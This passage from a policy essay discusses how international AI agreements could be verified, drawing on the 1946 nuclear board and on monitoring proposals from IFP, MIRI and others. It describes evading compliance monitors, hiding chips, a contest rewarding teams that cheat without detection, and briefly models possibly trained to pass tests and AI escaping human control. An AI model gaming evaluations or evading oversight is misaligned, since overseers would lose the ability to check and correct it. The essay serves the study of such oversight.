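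Government agencies had described the same discoveries three days earlier, in two notices with quite different tones. Three agencies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both may be accurate, but someone without access to the findings can't tell how much weight to give each.

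This matters for a computing limit because some of the proposed monitors rely on cryptography. A chip that reports on its own work has to sign its reports with signatures that nobody can forge. The joint statement names no algorithm, so a public panel can't tell whether the weaknesses affect a particular design's signatures, though a cleared panel probably could. A designer could also switch to the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the companies say are unaffected by the findings. But Chinese officials would have to accept that assurance from two American companies and a government that had seen the secret findings.

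### What the nuclear precedent does and doesn't offer

Some of these problems resemble those the Board of Consultants faced. A data center, like a nuclear reactor, can serve a lawful or a forbidden purpose, so an inspector has to judge how the owner is using it. Specialized chips play nearly the same role in AI that uranium played in bombs. MIRI's plan to concentrate chips in monitored facilities follows the same logic as the board's plan for uranium mines, because any large stock elsewhere would be suspicious however its owner used it.

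The US government controlled nearly everything the 1946 board needed to see and could order its officials to provide access. Private companies, however, hold most of the facts about AI, and they have customers, investors and rivals to consider when deciding what to share.

AI has also spread much further than the atomic bomb had in its early years. Only the United States had the bomb until 1949, but IFP estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models by around eight months. MIRI's researchers think that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Governments also can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so they can't control it the way they guard uranium.

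Facts about AI also go out of date faster. The 1946 board hoped its assumptions would hold for a decade or two. In August 2026, IFP cited a seven-month doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete, but that figure was out of date by November.

Verifying an AI agreement looks harder in most respects than verifying a nuclear one. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but a training run's main outward signs are heat and electricity use, which are common to all data centers. But the 1946 board feared that inspectors would take industrial secrets, and several of IFP's methods would let a machine confirm compliance while revealing almost nothing else. It is too early to count on these methods, but if they work, inspections could be less intrusive than anything the board could have proposed.

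### Who has proposed new bodies

IFP mainly proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which industry and the Commerce Department's AI testing center would lead jointly. It would pay for research, set up test hardware and advise diplomats on what could be verified under an agreement. An ideal cluster of chips for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

The consortium could also run a contest in which each team, perhaps from a company or a national AI institute, would receive a small data center and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught and to teams that proved another team had cheated. A board could then use the measured detection rates, much as the Group of Scientific Experts learned from trials with real seismic stations. The rates would apply only to declared data centers, so intelligence agencies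 would still have to look for hidden ones.

Other proposals call for permanent bodies to oversee AI. MIRI's agreement would have an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that every leading company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a mix of public and secret parts, since companies would publish their safety frameworks and send confidential risk reports to the Commerce Department.

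None of these bodies would be a temporary board that compares international options in one public report and one classified report. IFP's 23 recommendations cover the research, intelligence and talks with China that such a board would need, but leave open who would combine the results for a decision.

### Objections and replies

A board that relies on companies for its evidence may end up serving them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority there that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

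METR's later reviews are a partial answer. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week investigation, and it published conclusions that the company must have disliked. Gyges's point about authority still stands, because METR was there by invitation and Anthropic decided what readers could see. A board with legal powers would have a stronger position. IFP's consortium has a similar weakness, since companies would help lead it and might favor monitors that reveal only what they are willing to disclose. The contest would help, because a company can't easily protect a weak monitor when other teams win prizes for defeating it.

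Delay is a serious objection when AI is moving this fast. METR's investigation covered one company and one main subject. IFP names seven leading American developers, and visiting them one after another at the same pace would take 77 weeks. Seven teams working at once would finish in eleven weeks with about 18 full-time people, if every company let them in. A well-funded board could do this, but not one whose members come in two days a month. Work that is useful under several agreements, such as testing monitors and counting chips, can also start before anyone appoints a board.

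Experts may also disagree too much for a board to help. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies may have trained their models to do well on existing tests. Cotra objects to safety standards that rest on opaque judgment, and a classified report could easily add more of it.

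This objection is strongest on the question of how large a training run must be to be dangerous. It is much weaker on whether a meter can tell training from inference, because engineers can test that. IFP also suggests that concrete thresholds could help opposing camps compromise, though the camps would still have to agree on who measures whether AI has crossed one.

The hardest objection to answer is that other countries will not trust one government's secret findings. IFP's own program would give China grounds for suspicion, because it recommends joint guidelines with China but also recommends that US intelligence agencies spy on Chinese regulators, company executives and laboratory computer systems. If an American board concluded from secret evidence that China could hide 1,000 chips, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that the figure served American interests.

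Joint technical work could reduce how much anyone has to take on trust. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese scholars, discuss turning broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. They group verification methods into those based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and they want research that both the United States and China trust. For example, American and Chinese engineers could buy the same meter, install it in a test data center that neither government controls, and publish how often it misclassifies training as inference.

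Each government could then use its own intelligence to judge whether the other was hiding chips. MIRI's draft allows this by supporting independent verification by both countries. Neither would have to accept the other's secret estimate, but they might reach different conclusions from the same public tests. They would also need a rule for flaws that one side discovers later, because a government that secretly knew how to fool the meter could cheat while the other relied on it.
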